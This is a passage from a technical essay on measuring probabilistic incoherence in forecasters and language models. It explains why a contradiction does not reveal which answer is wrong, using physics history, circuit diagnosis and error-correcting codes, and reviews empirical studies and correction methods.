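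This kind of screening reduces false alarms but can't rule them out, because the screening model can also misinterpret a question. In the Polymarket study, later checks rejected nearly all the pairs of markets that a model had classified as dependent. Andrews's approach is safer because the judge first lists the possible worlds, such as each combination of rain or no rain in Boston and New York, and then builds every question from that list. The way the questions are built guarantees the relations between them, as it did for the ranges of stock returns, but the model answering them still has to interpret them as the judge meant.

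### One answer or the average of many

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Paleka and colleagues compare this to an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, which is hardly a reason to discard the model.

Suppose a model's answers to A and to "not A" both average 50%, but each answer varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The sum of two answers then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a total of 110% is unremarkable. Anyone who acts on those two answers is still relying on an incoherent pair, and whatever the correct probabilities are, at least one answer is off by 5 points or more. But the pair doesn't show that the model's average answers are incoherent. If the judge asks each question 50 times and the two averages add up to 110%, chance is an implausible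 explanation, because the standard deviation of that total is only 1 point.

The judge has to average the answers before measuring the mismatch. Measuring the size of the mismatch for each pair and then averaging the sizes would give about 5.6 points for this model, if its answers follow a bell curve. More repetitions wouldn't lower that figure, because positive and negative differences cancel only when the answers are averaged first. An average of coherent lists is always coherent, so if the averages are incoherent, at least one of the lists must be too.

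Paleka and colleagues deal with noise by ignoring small violations. They count a pair of answers to a question and its negation as a failure only if it is at least as bad as 0.5 and 0.6. One of their two measures is the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. For stated probabilities p and q, it is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

This measure gives 0.01 for answers of 0.5 and 0.6, which miss a total of 1 by 0.1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 miss by the same amount but score 0.057, because the rule gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. The other measure is the distance, in standard deviations, between the answers and those of a hypothetical forecaster who runs a simulation many times and reports how often each event happens. A fixed threshold is convenient, but it misses a small bias that appears every time and still flags an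 occasional large error that occurs by chance.

Reason and colleagues distinguish incoherence from large changes in belief when they test how models update. A forecaster who moves from 50% to 80% half the time and to 20% the other half is coherent, because the changes average out to zero. One who moves from 50% to 55% whatever the evidence is incoherent, because the change is predictable, even though it is small. Their "incoherence ratio" divides the square of the average shift by the spread of individual shifts around it, so it is zero for the first forecaster and infinite for the second. They draw the new data from the model's own predictions, because with real data the ratio would reflect inaccuracy as well as incoherence.

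A betting test can detect incoherence while limiting false alarms. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and, before each new update, bets that the prediction will move in the average direction of the earlier updates. If the model is coherent, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The judge can therefore stop and declare the model incoherent as soon as the gambler has $20. Failing to reach $20 doesn't show that the model is coherent, because the bias may be too small to detect in the time available.

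Averaging doesn't work for yes-or-no answers. Suppose a judge asks a model three times about A, B and "A and B", and takes the majority answer to each question:

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second run | Yes | No | No |
| Third run | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every run is consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other.

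## Why a violation does not show which answer is wrong

Suppose a judge has dealt with all these complications. One system answered both questions on the same evidence, the questions really are opposites, and the answers, averaged over many runs, are 0.6 for A and 0.6 for "not A". If the right probabilities are coherent, at least one answer is off by 0.1 or more. The judge still can't say which, because many right answers would fit:

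| Right probabilities for A and "not A" | Error in the answer about A | Error in the answer about "not A" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | None | 0.2 too high |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 too high | 0.1 too high |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 too high | None |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.3 too low | 0.5 too high |

In every row the two errors add up to 0.2, if an answer that is too low counts as a negative error. The judge knows this sum but not how much of it comes from each answer. Any argument from the numbers alone that showed the answer about A was wrong would also show the answer about "not A" was wrong, because the two numbers are the same.

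Unequal answers don't show which one is wrong either. If the system gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation, the right pair could be 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.5 and 0.5. Yes-or-no answers and preferences raise the same difficulty. In the cycle of three rivers, any of the three comparisons could be the false one.

### Asking more questions

A judge who suspects the answer to a target question about A might test it with auxiliary questions about paraphrases of A, consequences of A and combinations of A with other events. Kato proves that this never works without further assumptions. The judge can prove no more calibration error for the target than they could from the target's answers alone, however many auxiliary questions they add. If the target is a single question that could turn out either way, they can prove no error at all.

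The proof constructs a possible set of facts under which the system's answers about the target are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the system gives the target, A, a probability of 0.6 in every case, and let A be true in a random 60% of the cases. Whenever A is true, pick a world in which it is true and let that world settle all the auxiliary questions. Whenever A is false, do the same with a world in which it is false. The judge can't rule this out, because the system's answers to the auxiliary questions place no limits on the facts. For example, suppose the only auxiliary question is "not A", and the system gives it 0.6 too. "Not A" is true in 40% of the cases, so that answer is 0.2 too high, and the whole error is in the auxiliary answer. If "not A" is the target instead, the same construction puts the whole error in the answer about A.

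A violation does not show which answer is wrong, even when most of the answers agree. If the system assigns A a probability of 0.6 and assigns each of nine paraphrases of A 0.4, the 0.6 may be right and the other nine answers wrong.

The order of the questions does not show which answer is wrong either. In one of Kato's examples, a system assigns probability 0.8 to A and 0.8 to "not A". Neither answer alone proves an error, but together they prove an average error of 0.3. Whichever question the judge asks second, its answer will seem responsible for the whole error.

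The exception is a claim that is certain or impossible. If a system gives 90% to "it will rain tomorrow or it won't", that answer must be wrong, because the claim is true whatever the weather and its probability is 100%.

For all other targets, the judge needs to know something about the auxiliaries. Suppose a system's average answers to A and "not A" add up to 1.19, like the pair in Jev's documentation. The calibration errors on the two questions then add up to at least 0.19, so at least one is 0.095 or more. If an auditor has checked a sample of the "not A" answers against the truth and found them off by at most 0.05, the answers about A must be off by at least 0.14. Kato mentions limits of this kind as one way to attribute the error, but doesn't develop the idea.

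### A failed prediction

Physicists have long had the same problem with their theories. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment never tests one hypothesis by itself. To make a prediction, a physicist combines the hypothesis with many other assumptions, including some about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis, the other assumptions and the observation form an inconsistent set, like the three answers about the logic lecture. If the observation is right, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the physicist can't tell which from the failure alone.

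Duhem's best-known example concerns light. Newton's followers thought light was a stream of particles, and their theory implied that it travelled faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travelled more slowly in water. The physicist François Arago, who had proposed the test, expected it to decide whether light was a body or a wave. Duhem argued that the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water and air attract and repel the particles. He thought physicists who cared enough about the particle theory could have made it fit Foucault's result by changing those assumptions.

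Duhem also thought it would have been foolish to try. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the particle theory for years with one correction after another, but gave it up after Foucault's experiment. In Duhem's view, Biot did so out of good sense, though logic didn't require it.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't dissect the patient and has to guess where the illness is from its effects on the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each piece until he finds the broken one. A judge who has only a system's answers, and no way to check any of them separately, is in the doctor's position.

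### Uranus and Mercury

The error may also be in an unstated assumption. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated for it. Urbain Le Verrier, quoted in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024), recalled that people had proposed resistance from the ether, a large moon of Uranus, an unknown planet, or a law of gravitation that weakened so far from the Sun. Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position, which showed that astronomers had been wrong to assume the Sun had only seven planets.

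Mercury's orbit showed a similar discrepancy. Its perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. By Berche and Medina's modern figures, it moves 5,599.7 arcseconds a century as seen from Earth, or about a degree and a half. A slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,025.6 arcseconds, and the pull of the other planets for about 531.5. That leaves about 43 arcseconds a century unexplained. Le Verrier put the excess at 38 in 1859, and Simon Newcomb raised the estimate to 42.95 in 1882.

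According to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, astronomers tried two kinds of explanation in the late nineteenth century. Some looked for unseen matter near the Sun, such as a planet they named Vulcan. Others changed the law of gravitation. In Newton's law, the force falls off with the square of the distance. Asaph Hall showed that changing the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 would produce the missing 43 arcseconds.

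A judge in 1899 could not have chosen between these explanations from the mismatch alone, because either could account for it. Experience would probably have favoured Vulcan, since an unseen planet had explained the mismatch for Uranus. Astronomers were still looking for Vulcan on eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908 (*The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*, 2014). But Newton's theory was at fault, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the excess without a new planet.

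The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* argues that the two cases give reason to expect little help from Duhem's good sense, because sensible astronomers responded the same way in both and succeeded in only one.

Evidence besides Mercury's orbit did count against particular explanations. Hall's exponent gave the wrong results for the other planets. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that Vulcan would have needed 1.6 times the mass of Mercury, and that people might then have seen it even in antiquity.

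### Narrowing the suspects in a circuit

When several checks share some of their premises, a judge can combine the results systematically. Computer scientists worked out how to do this for broken machines. de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, use a circuit of three multipliers and two adders:

| Part | What it receives | Correct result | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
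| Multiplier 1 | 3 and 2 | 6 | Not measured |
| Multiplier 2 | 2 and 3 | 6 | Not measured |
| Multiplier 3 | 2 and 3 | 6 | Not measured |
| Adder 1 | The results of multipliers 1 and 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Adder 2 | The results of multipliers 2 and 3 | 12 | 12 |

If adder 1, multiplier 1 and multiplier 2 all worked, the first output would be 12. It is 10, so at least one of the three is broken. A set of parts that can't all be working is called a conflict set.

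The second output is correct, but it leads to another conflict set. If adder 2 and multiplier 3 work, then multiplier 3 produces 6, and multiplier 2 must supply the other 6 for adder 2 to produce 12. If multiplier 1 and adder 1 also work, the first output should be 6 + 6 = 12, but it isn't. So at least one of adder 1, adder 2, multiplier 1 and multiplier 3 is broken.

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of broken parts, meaning that the observations would be impossible if any part in the set worked along with every part outside it. He proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it miss a conflict set. A diagnosis must hit every conflict set because it assumes that every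 part outside it works. If it missed one, all the parts in that conflict set would have to be working, which is impossible.

The circuit has four diagnoses:

- Adder 1 is broken.
- Multiplier 1 is broken.
- Multiplier 2 and adder 2 are broken.
- Multiplier 2 and multiplier 3 are broken.

Multiplier 2 can't be the only broken part. It would have to produce 4 to make the first output 10, and the second output would then be 10 as well. Another fault would have to raise the second output back to 12.

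Narrowing the possibilities to four already requires an assumption. Five parts can be working or broken in 32 combinations, and the two measurements exclude only five of these. All five parts could be broken, for example. Reiter sets such possibilities aside by assuming no more faults than the observations require, which he calls the principle of parsimony. If the engineer also assumes that only one part is broken, that part must belong to both conflict sets, so it is either adder 1 or multiplier 1.

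The method applies to a system's answers if we treat each answer as a part. A group of answers that can't all be right is a conflict set. The answers a bettor bets on in a Dutch book also form a conflict set, because the sure profit doesn't depend on any other answer. If at most k of n contradictory yes-or-no answers can be true together, at least n − k must be false, and the smallest hitting set has n − k members. An answer belongs to every diagnosis only if it forms a conflict set by itself, like the 90% for "it will rain tomorrow or it won't".

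### A 94% suspicion of the wrong part

De Kleer and Williams then estimate which diagnosis is most likely. They assume that each part fails independently with a probability of 1%, so double faults are rare. After both outputs are measured, adder 1 and multiplier 1 are the most likely faults, at 47.8% each. The best next step is to measure the output of multiplier 1, because this distinguishes between the two. The measurement gives 6, the correct value, and the probability that adder 1 is the only broken part rises to 94.2%.

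In fact adder 1 works. De Kleer and Williams set up the example so that multiplier 2's result is 2 too low and adder 2 adds 2 too much, and the two faults cancel in the second output. The next measurement shows that multiplier 2 has turned 2 and 3 into 4, so it must be broken. The last measurement shows that multiplier 3 has produced 6, so adder 2 has turned 4 and 6 into 12 and is broken too. The probability that adder 1 is also broken falls to 1%.

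The arithmetic behind the 94.2% figure is correct. If parts fail independently, and as rarely as assumed, an engineer who blames adder 1 at that stage will usually be right. But if multiplier 2 and adder 2 came from the same bad batch, they might often fail together, and the figure would be far too high. De Kleer and Williams say that their approach could cover dependent faults but would need a great deal of data.

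The last two measurements also differ in kind from the first two. The engineer looked at one part's input and output, as Duhem's watchmaker would. A judge can do something similar by looking up the true answer to one of the questions, if it is available.

### Detecting an error and locating it

Engineers who send data over noisy lines can choose a code that detects an error or one that locates it. The simplest code adds a parity bit, a final 0 or 1 that makes the total number of 1s even. The message 1011 has three 1s, so the sender transmits 10111. If one bit flips on the way, the receiver counts an odd number of 1s, which shows that an error occurred but not which of the five bits is wrong.

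Asking a system a question and its negation works much like a parity check, where an extra bit makes the number of 1s in a message even. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd, which reveals an error but not which bit is wrong. Similarly, if the system says yes to both A and "not A", one answer must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Both checks can also miss errors that occur in pairs. Two flipped bits make the total even again, and a system that gets both A and "not A" wrong gives consistent answers.

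Richard Hamming published a code in 1950 that can also locate an error. One version has seven bits, of which four carry the message and three are parity bits. The receiver makes three checks, each of which should find an even number of 1s:

| Check | Positions it covers |
|---|---|
| Check 1 | 1, 3, 5 and 7 |
| Check 2 | 2, 3, 6 and 7 |
| Check 4 | 4, 5, 6 and 7 |

The numbers of the failed checks add up to the position of the flipped bit. If the bit in position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6. Three checks can pass or fail in eight patterns, one for each of the seven positions and one for a message without errors.

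Every pattern of failed checks already indicates a single error, so none is left to indicate two. If the bits in positions 1 and 7 both flip, check 1 covers both and passes, while checks 2 and 4 fail. The receiver concludes that position 6 is wrong and flips it, leaving three errors instead of two. So the receiver can trust the correction only if two flips in one message are very unlikely. Engineers can measure how noisy a line is by sending known messages. A judge would need the same kind of information about a system's mistakes.

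### Two answers against one

Even three probabilities may not be enough to locate an error. Suppose a system gives 0.7 for A, 0.5 for "not A" and 0.5 for a paraphrase of A. The answer about "not A" implies 0.5 for A, which agrees with the paraphrase. The first answer conflicts with each of the other two, so either the first is wrong or both of the others are.

If errors are rare and independent, the first answer is the obvious suspect. Say each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. The probability that only the first is wrong is

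0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 4.5%,

and the probability that only the other two are wrong is

0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.24%.

The first diagnosis is 19 times as likely. The true ratio should be higher, because two independent mistakes would also have to produce the same number.

But the two answers of 0.5 may have a common cause. A forecaster who doesn't understand a question may well answer 50%, and people often word negations and paraphrases more awkwardly than the original question. Suppose awkward wording confuses the system 20% of the time, and when it does, both answers are 50%. The first answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. Then the probability that only the first is wrong is 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%, and the probability that only the other two are wrong is 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%. The majority is almost five times as likely to be wrong as the first answer.

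The three answers are the same in both cases, so the judge can't tell from them which description of the errors is correct. Questions with known answers could help by showing whether the answers to negations and paraphrases tend to be wrong together.

Using different models for the second and third answers may make shared errors less likely, but doesn't rule them out. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the observation that two experts who disagree on a test can't both be completely correct, but two who agree on every answer could still have any score, including zero for both.

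Corrada-Emmanuel uses disagreements to build alarms for language models that grade other work. Suppose two graders answer ten yes-or-no questions and disagree on four. Each disagreement means that one of the two is wrong, so at least one grader has made two or more mistakes. If the user requires 90% accuracy, an alarm can show that at least one grader has fallen short, but not which one.

If two models each accept both a claim and its negation, they provably share an error, because one of the two statements is false and both models accepted it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses this to derive a lower bound on shared error that needs no correct answers. In one of its illustrations, the bound counts six cases in which both models accepted both statements. It misses four others in which both models made the same error without contradicting themselves, because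 these look the same as cases in which both models are right when the correct answers are unknown. More unlabelled answers can't raise the bound unless the judge makes an assumption about which claims are true. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement usually assume, for example, that the models' errors are independent given the truth.

### What the nearest coherent list does

A judge who can't identify the wrong answer can still move the whole list to the nearest coherent one. This looks impartial, but "nearest" depends on how the judge measures distance. For the answers 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, three common measures give three different results:

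| What the judge makes as small as possible | New probability of A and its paraphrase | New probability of "not A" | Share of the total change that falls on the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the changes | 0.50 | 0.50 | All of it |
| The sum of the squared changes | 0.57 | 0.43 | Half |
| The largest single change | 0.60 | 0.40 | A third |

The first measure assigns all the blame to the first answer, and the last divides it equally, even though the judge has the same three numbers each time and no further information about A.

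For answers of 0.6 and 0.6, minimizing the sum of the changes doesn't give a single result, because lowering either answer by 0.2 gives the same sum as lowering both by 0.1. Minimizing the sum of squares gives only 0.5 and 0.5, but that is because squaring gives one large change more weight than two small ones with the same total.

Each measure can be justified by an assumption about the errors. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the list with the smallest sum of squares is the one that makes the system's answers most probable. If most errors are tiny and a few are large, the sum of the changes is a better choice. A judge who has reason to trust some answers more than others can give changes to the trusted answers more weight. With the sum of squares and four times the weight on "not A", answers of 0.6 for A and 0.6 for "not A" become 0.44 and 0.56.

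The judge can also accidentally change which answer is corrected more by asking one question more often. Suppose the system gives 0.6 to A and 0.6 to each of nine wordings of "not A". Minimizing the sum of squared changes now moves A from 0.6 to 0.42, but "not A" only from 0.6 to 0.58. That may be reasonable if the nine answers are independent, but if the system is repeating one opinion, the judge has counted a single piece of evidence nine times.

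## Incoherence measured in AI systems, and what removing it achieves

A consistency check can count how often a system contradicts itself, even when it can't show which answer is wrong. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues counted contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. On a board without pawns or castling, the pieces move the same way in every direction, so rotating or reflecting the board can't change who is winning.

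Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 random positions of this kind, rotated or reflected each one in seven ways, and recorded the largest difference between Leela's evaluations. They ran three more checks on 400,000 positions from a database of games:

| Check | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
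| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides' pieces | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The 0.6% in the first row is about 1,200 positions, and for each of them at least one evaluation is off by more than 0.125. Such errors can matter in play. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move lets White force checkmate.

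Random positions are an inefficient way to find the worst failures, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies positions and keeps those where Leela's evaluations are most inconsistent. With a stronger setting of Leela, the evaluations differed by more than 0.75 in 0.09% of these positions, compared with 0.01% of random ones. But they differed by more than 0.05 in only 8.9% of these positions, compared with 15.0% of random ones. A failure rate therefore depends on both the engine and how the positions are chosen. Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

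Language models did much worse. On pairs of forecasting questions that negated each other, the two probabilities should add up to 1. GPT-3.5's sum was off by more than 0.2 in 53% of cases, and GPT-4's in 11%. GPT-4's advantage was much smaller on Bayes' rule, which requires that p(A given B) × p(B) = p(B given A) × p(A). GPT-3.5 strongly violated it in 69% of cases and GPT-4 in 59%. Both models are now several generations old.

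### Ten checks and the Brier score

None of this shows whether more coherent forecasters are also more accurate. To find out, Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't know the answers. The outcomes were known by late August 2024, so the researchers could check the forecasts. A language model used these questions to create 500 groups of related questions for each of ten consistency checks. The researchers then tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

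OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed more than half of the negation checks and more than half of the paraphrase checks. A model fails a check if its answers are at least as inconsistent as assigning probabilities of 0.5 to A and 0.6 to "not A".

For each check, Paleka and colleagues then calculated the correlation across forecasters between the average violation and the Brier score. Both are penalties, so a positive correlation means that the more coherent forecasters were more accurate. Here are some of the results for violations measured by a trader's guaranteed profit:

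| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "A and B" within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

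On the news questions, forecasters with worse negation failures tended to be more accurate. The two checks on conditional probabilities did well on both sets of questions, so their results are less likely to be due to luck.

A possible reason is that conditional checks are hard to pass without thinking about the question. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks, including negation and paraphrase. It fails the first rule in the table, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and the three-event version of that rule. It also fails the check that requires the probability of "A or B" to equal the probability of A plus that of "B without A". So a judge who uses only the easier checks may reward answers that stay close to 50%.

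### Fourteen questions about one stock return

Andrews and Sarkar left less room for trivial answers by asking about every event that could be built from a fixed set of possibilities. They showed each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and divided the next day's return into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 16 events, or 14 without the impossible event and the certain one. They asked the model about each of the 14 in a separate session. Answering 50% every time would be badly incoherent, because the four single ranges would add up to 200%, and a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of 0.25 per dollar of stake.

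They tested 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. So for an average combination, at least one of Mistral's 14 answers was off by about 20 percentage points or more.

The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. A forecaster who knew nothing about stocks and gave each range 25% would be coherent and would score 0.214 whatever happened. The best model's score was less than 10% better than that, and the worst model's was slightly worse. The models still ranked very similarly by guaranteed profit and by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

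Andrews and Sarkar then varied how they grouped the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model. When they asked all 14 at once, the incoherence almost disappeared, and what remained was about as much as rounding would cause. Asking about an event together with its complement also reduced incoherence, while pairing less closely related events increased it. The model can evidently give coherent answers when it gets the questions together, but that doesn't help when different users ask them in separate conversations.

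Irrelevant remarks had the opposite effect, and some raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. An admittedly uninformed guess that "the probability is around 70%" and a statement that the user felt optimistic were the most damaging. A mention of that morning's coffee also made a measurable difference. Even a useful headline about the company made the answers considerably less coherent. Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions.

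A judge's incoherence also depends on how it obtains a probability. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, on 480 pairs of statements and their negations. When they took the probability from the model's likelihood of beginning its answer with "yes", the sum of a pair's probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. When the model wrote its probabilities out as numbers, the average difference was 0.122. For the decision model Jev, it was 0.064.

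Li and colleagues warn that a system can look coherent merely because it is confident. If it gives every statement a probability near 0 or 1, there is little room for small discrepancies, so it looks coherent as long as it doesn't contradict itself outright. They therefore also compared Jev with Qwen on pairs where both gave the statement a similar probability, and Jev was still more coherent.

### Predicting text and answering questions

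Some incoherence may come from training language models mainly to predict text. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves this for a simple case. Suppose half the authors in the training data assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write formally 60% of the time, and those who deny it, 40%.

A formal text then has a 60% chance of coming from someone who asserts the claim, and an informal one has a 40% chance. A model that predicts text perfectly will therefore give the claim 60% in a formal context and 40% in an informal one. Both are correct predictions of what people write, but they conflict as answers about the claim, because a user's choice of style is no evidence about whether it is true. A trader could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true from the model for 40 cents in an informal conversation and sell it back for 60 cents in a formal one.

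More data of the same kind wouldn't remove this difference, because the model has to learn it to predict well. Dragonevskiy also found large differences in practice when he asked small Qwen models the same questions in Russian and in English, with different answer formats. The guaranteed profit from trading between the two averaged 0.15 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.02 for the 3 billion model and 0.06 for the 7 billion model. He notes that this fits the theorem but doesn't test it.

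### Why coherent models tend to be more accurate

Incoherence directly worsens a Brier score. By the domination theorem, moving to the nearest coherent list lowers the total penalty by at least the squared distance moved. If the guaranteed profit is 0.199, that distance is at least 0.199, so the move would have lowered Mistral's total penalty by at least 0.04 over its 14 answers, or about 0.003 per answer. The best and worst Brier scores among the 15 models differed by 0.019. Incoherence may have raised Mistral's score by more than the minimum of 0.003, but that minimum alone doesn't explain a correlation of 0.91.

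General ability probably explains much of the rest. A stronger model knows more about the world and also makes fewer slips with negations and nested ranges, so its accuracy and coherence improve together. Paleka and colleagues accept that this accounts for part of the correlations they found between the two. They also compared the forecasters' Brier scores with the underlying models' error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Those correlations were 0.55 for the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions, slightly below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten coherence checks together. This suggests that the checks measure something relevant beyond exam performance, but eight models are too few to be confident of that.

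A better test would compare incoherence with the actual error in each probability. This is impossible for real events, because an outcome doesn't reveal what the right probability was. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, avoided this problem by inventing 1,000 small worlds. Each world's description gives the sizes of the four groups in a population and some evidence, such as a sensor reading and how likely each group was to produce it. The exact probability of any event can be calculated from this information.

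In one of these worlds, the correct probability of an event was 0.694. Jev gave 0.84 when Chen and Li asked a yes-or-no question and 0.97 when they offered a choice between two options. A judge who saw only these answers could prove only that their average error was at least 0.065, half the gap between them. The actual errors were 0.146 and 0.276, which average 0.211. The judge would miss most of the error because both answers were too high.

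In general, if p and p′ are two answers to the same question and q is the correct probability,

average error = |p − p′|/2 + the distance from q to the interval between p and p′.

The first term is visible to the judge and the second isn't. Across the four systems that Chen and Li tested, the visible part made up between 11% and 52% of the average error. The two extremes were Jev and Kev, an open-weight decision model:

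| System | Average gap between the two answers | Error the gap proves | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.294 |
| Jev | 0.194 | 0.097 | 0.186 |

Kev's answers were much more consistent with each other than Jev's, but much less accurate. The ranking reversed on a different pair of measures. When Chen and Li asked for probabilities of all the categories at once, Kev was somewhat more accurate than Jev. But the sum of its probabilities for an event and its complement differed from 1 by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.09 for Jev.

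Chen and Li also asked whether agreement could show when to trust a single system. They kept the half of the worlds in which a system's two answers were closest, and looked at the decisions those answers would lead to. For two of the four systems, the decisions were better than in a random half. Jev was the only system whose decisions were better than in the half where it was most confident. So disagreement is sometimes a useful warning, but a judge would have to test this on each system.

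### Adjusting answers afterwards

If incoherence caused much of the inaccuracy, removing it should make forecasts noticeably better. Paleka and colleagues tried removing it with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. The program takes a question, generates a related one, such as its negation, and asks a language model both. It then finds the coherent answers that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the model's original answers, and returns the new answer to the first question. It can repeat the process, starting from the adjusted answers.

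The result isn't automatically coherent. Suppose the model gives a question a probability of 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6 and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. The program combines the first two answers and returns about 0.55 for the original question, but it combines the last two and returns about 0.65 for the first paraphrase.

With GPT-4o-mini and up to four rounds, the program became more coherent on the checks it used, especially negation, but it didn't reliably improve on other checks or make more accurate forecasts. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation failures fell from 11% to 3% of cases, but paraphrase failures rose from 13% to 17%.

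This is consistent with the domination theorem, which guarantees a better total score across all the related questions in every world, but not a better score on the first question, the only one the program's users care about. If A is true, changing the probabilities of A and "not A" from 0.6 each to 0.5 each raises the penalty for the answer about A from 0.16 to 0.25. The total improves only because the penalty for the answer about "not A" falls from 0.36 to 0.25.

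Earlier studies of people had given more encouraging results. In 2008, Joel Predd, Daniel Osherson and two colleagues proposed combining a panel's forecasts by finding the coherent set of forecasts closest to all the members' answers, even if some members were incoherent or skipped questions. In 2013, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues asked each forecaster extra, logically related questions. They adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, and gave more weight to people whose original answers had been more coherent. The combined forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than a simple average.

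The extra questions also helped because people often say 50% when they mean that they have no idea. Related questions expose this, for example when someone gives 50% to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes. A panel also lets researchers choose whom to trust, whereas ArbitrageForecaster consults only one model, whose answers to related questions may well share the same mistakes.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found a way to make a language model's answers both coherent and accurate by also using the reasoning behind them. Moving to the nearest coherent list can change a correct answer, and the numbers alone don't show which answer to keep. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The reasoning behind the two forecasts might show which is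 better, for example if one forecast ignored the latest polls.

The forecaster was GPT-5.1 with web search, and the questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new ones. For each question, another model wrote its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 answered all of these separately, and its answers were often far from coherent. The probabilities in each set of alternatives should sum to 1, but their totals had a root-mean-square error of almost 0.5.

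Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, to read all the answers in a group, with the reasoning for each, and give new probabilities. Its training penalized inaccurate forecasts, incoherence and large departures from GPT-5.1's original answers about equally. They tested it on 1,587 later questions against several alternatives:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "the total must be 1" |
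|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten answers to the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent list | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation were less accurate than the two that left some in place. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as for the nearest coherent list. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about which answers are reliable, which the probabilities alone don't contain. The second row is also a reason for caution, because asking ten times and averaging gives two thirds of the improvement without using any logical relations.

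A better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In the world described earlier, the correct probability was 0.694 and Jev answered 0.84 and 0.97. If a wrong decision costs $1 and passing the case to a human costs 10 cents, the system should decide for itself only when its probability of being right is at least 90%. At 0.84 it passes the case on and loses 10 cents, while at 0.97 it answers yes and loses 30.6 cents on average. Picking one of the two answers at random would lose 20.3 cents on average.

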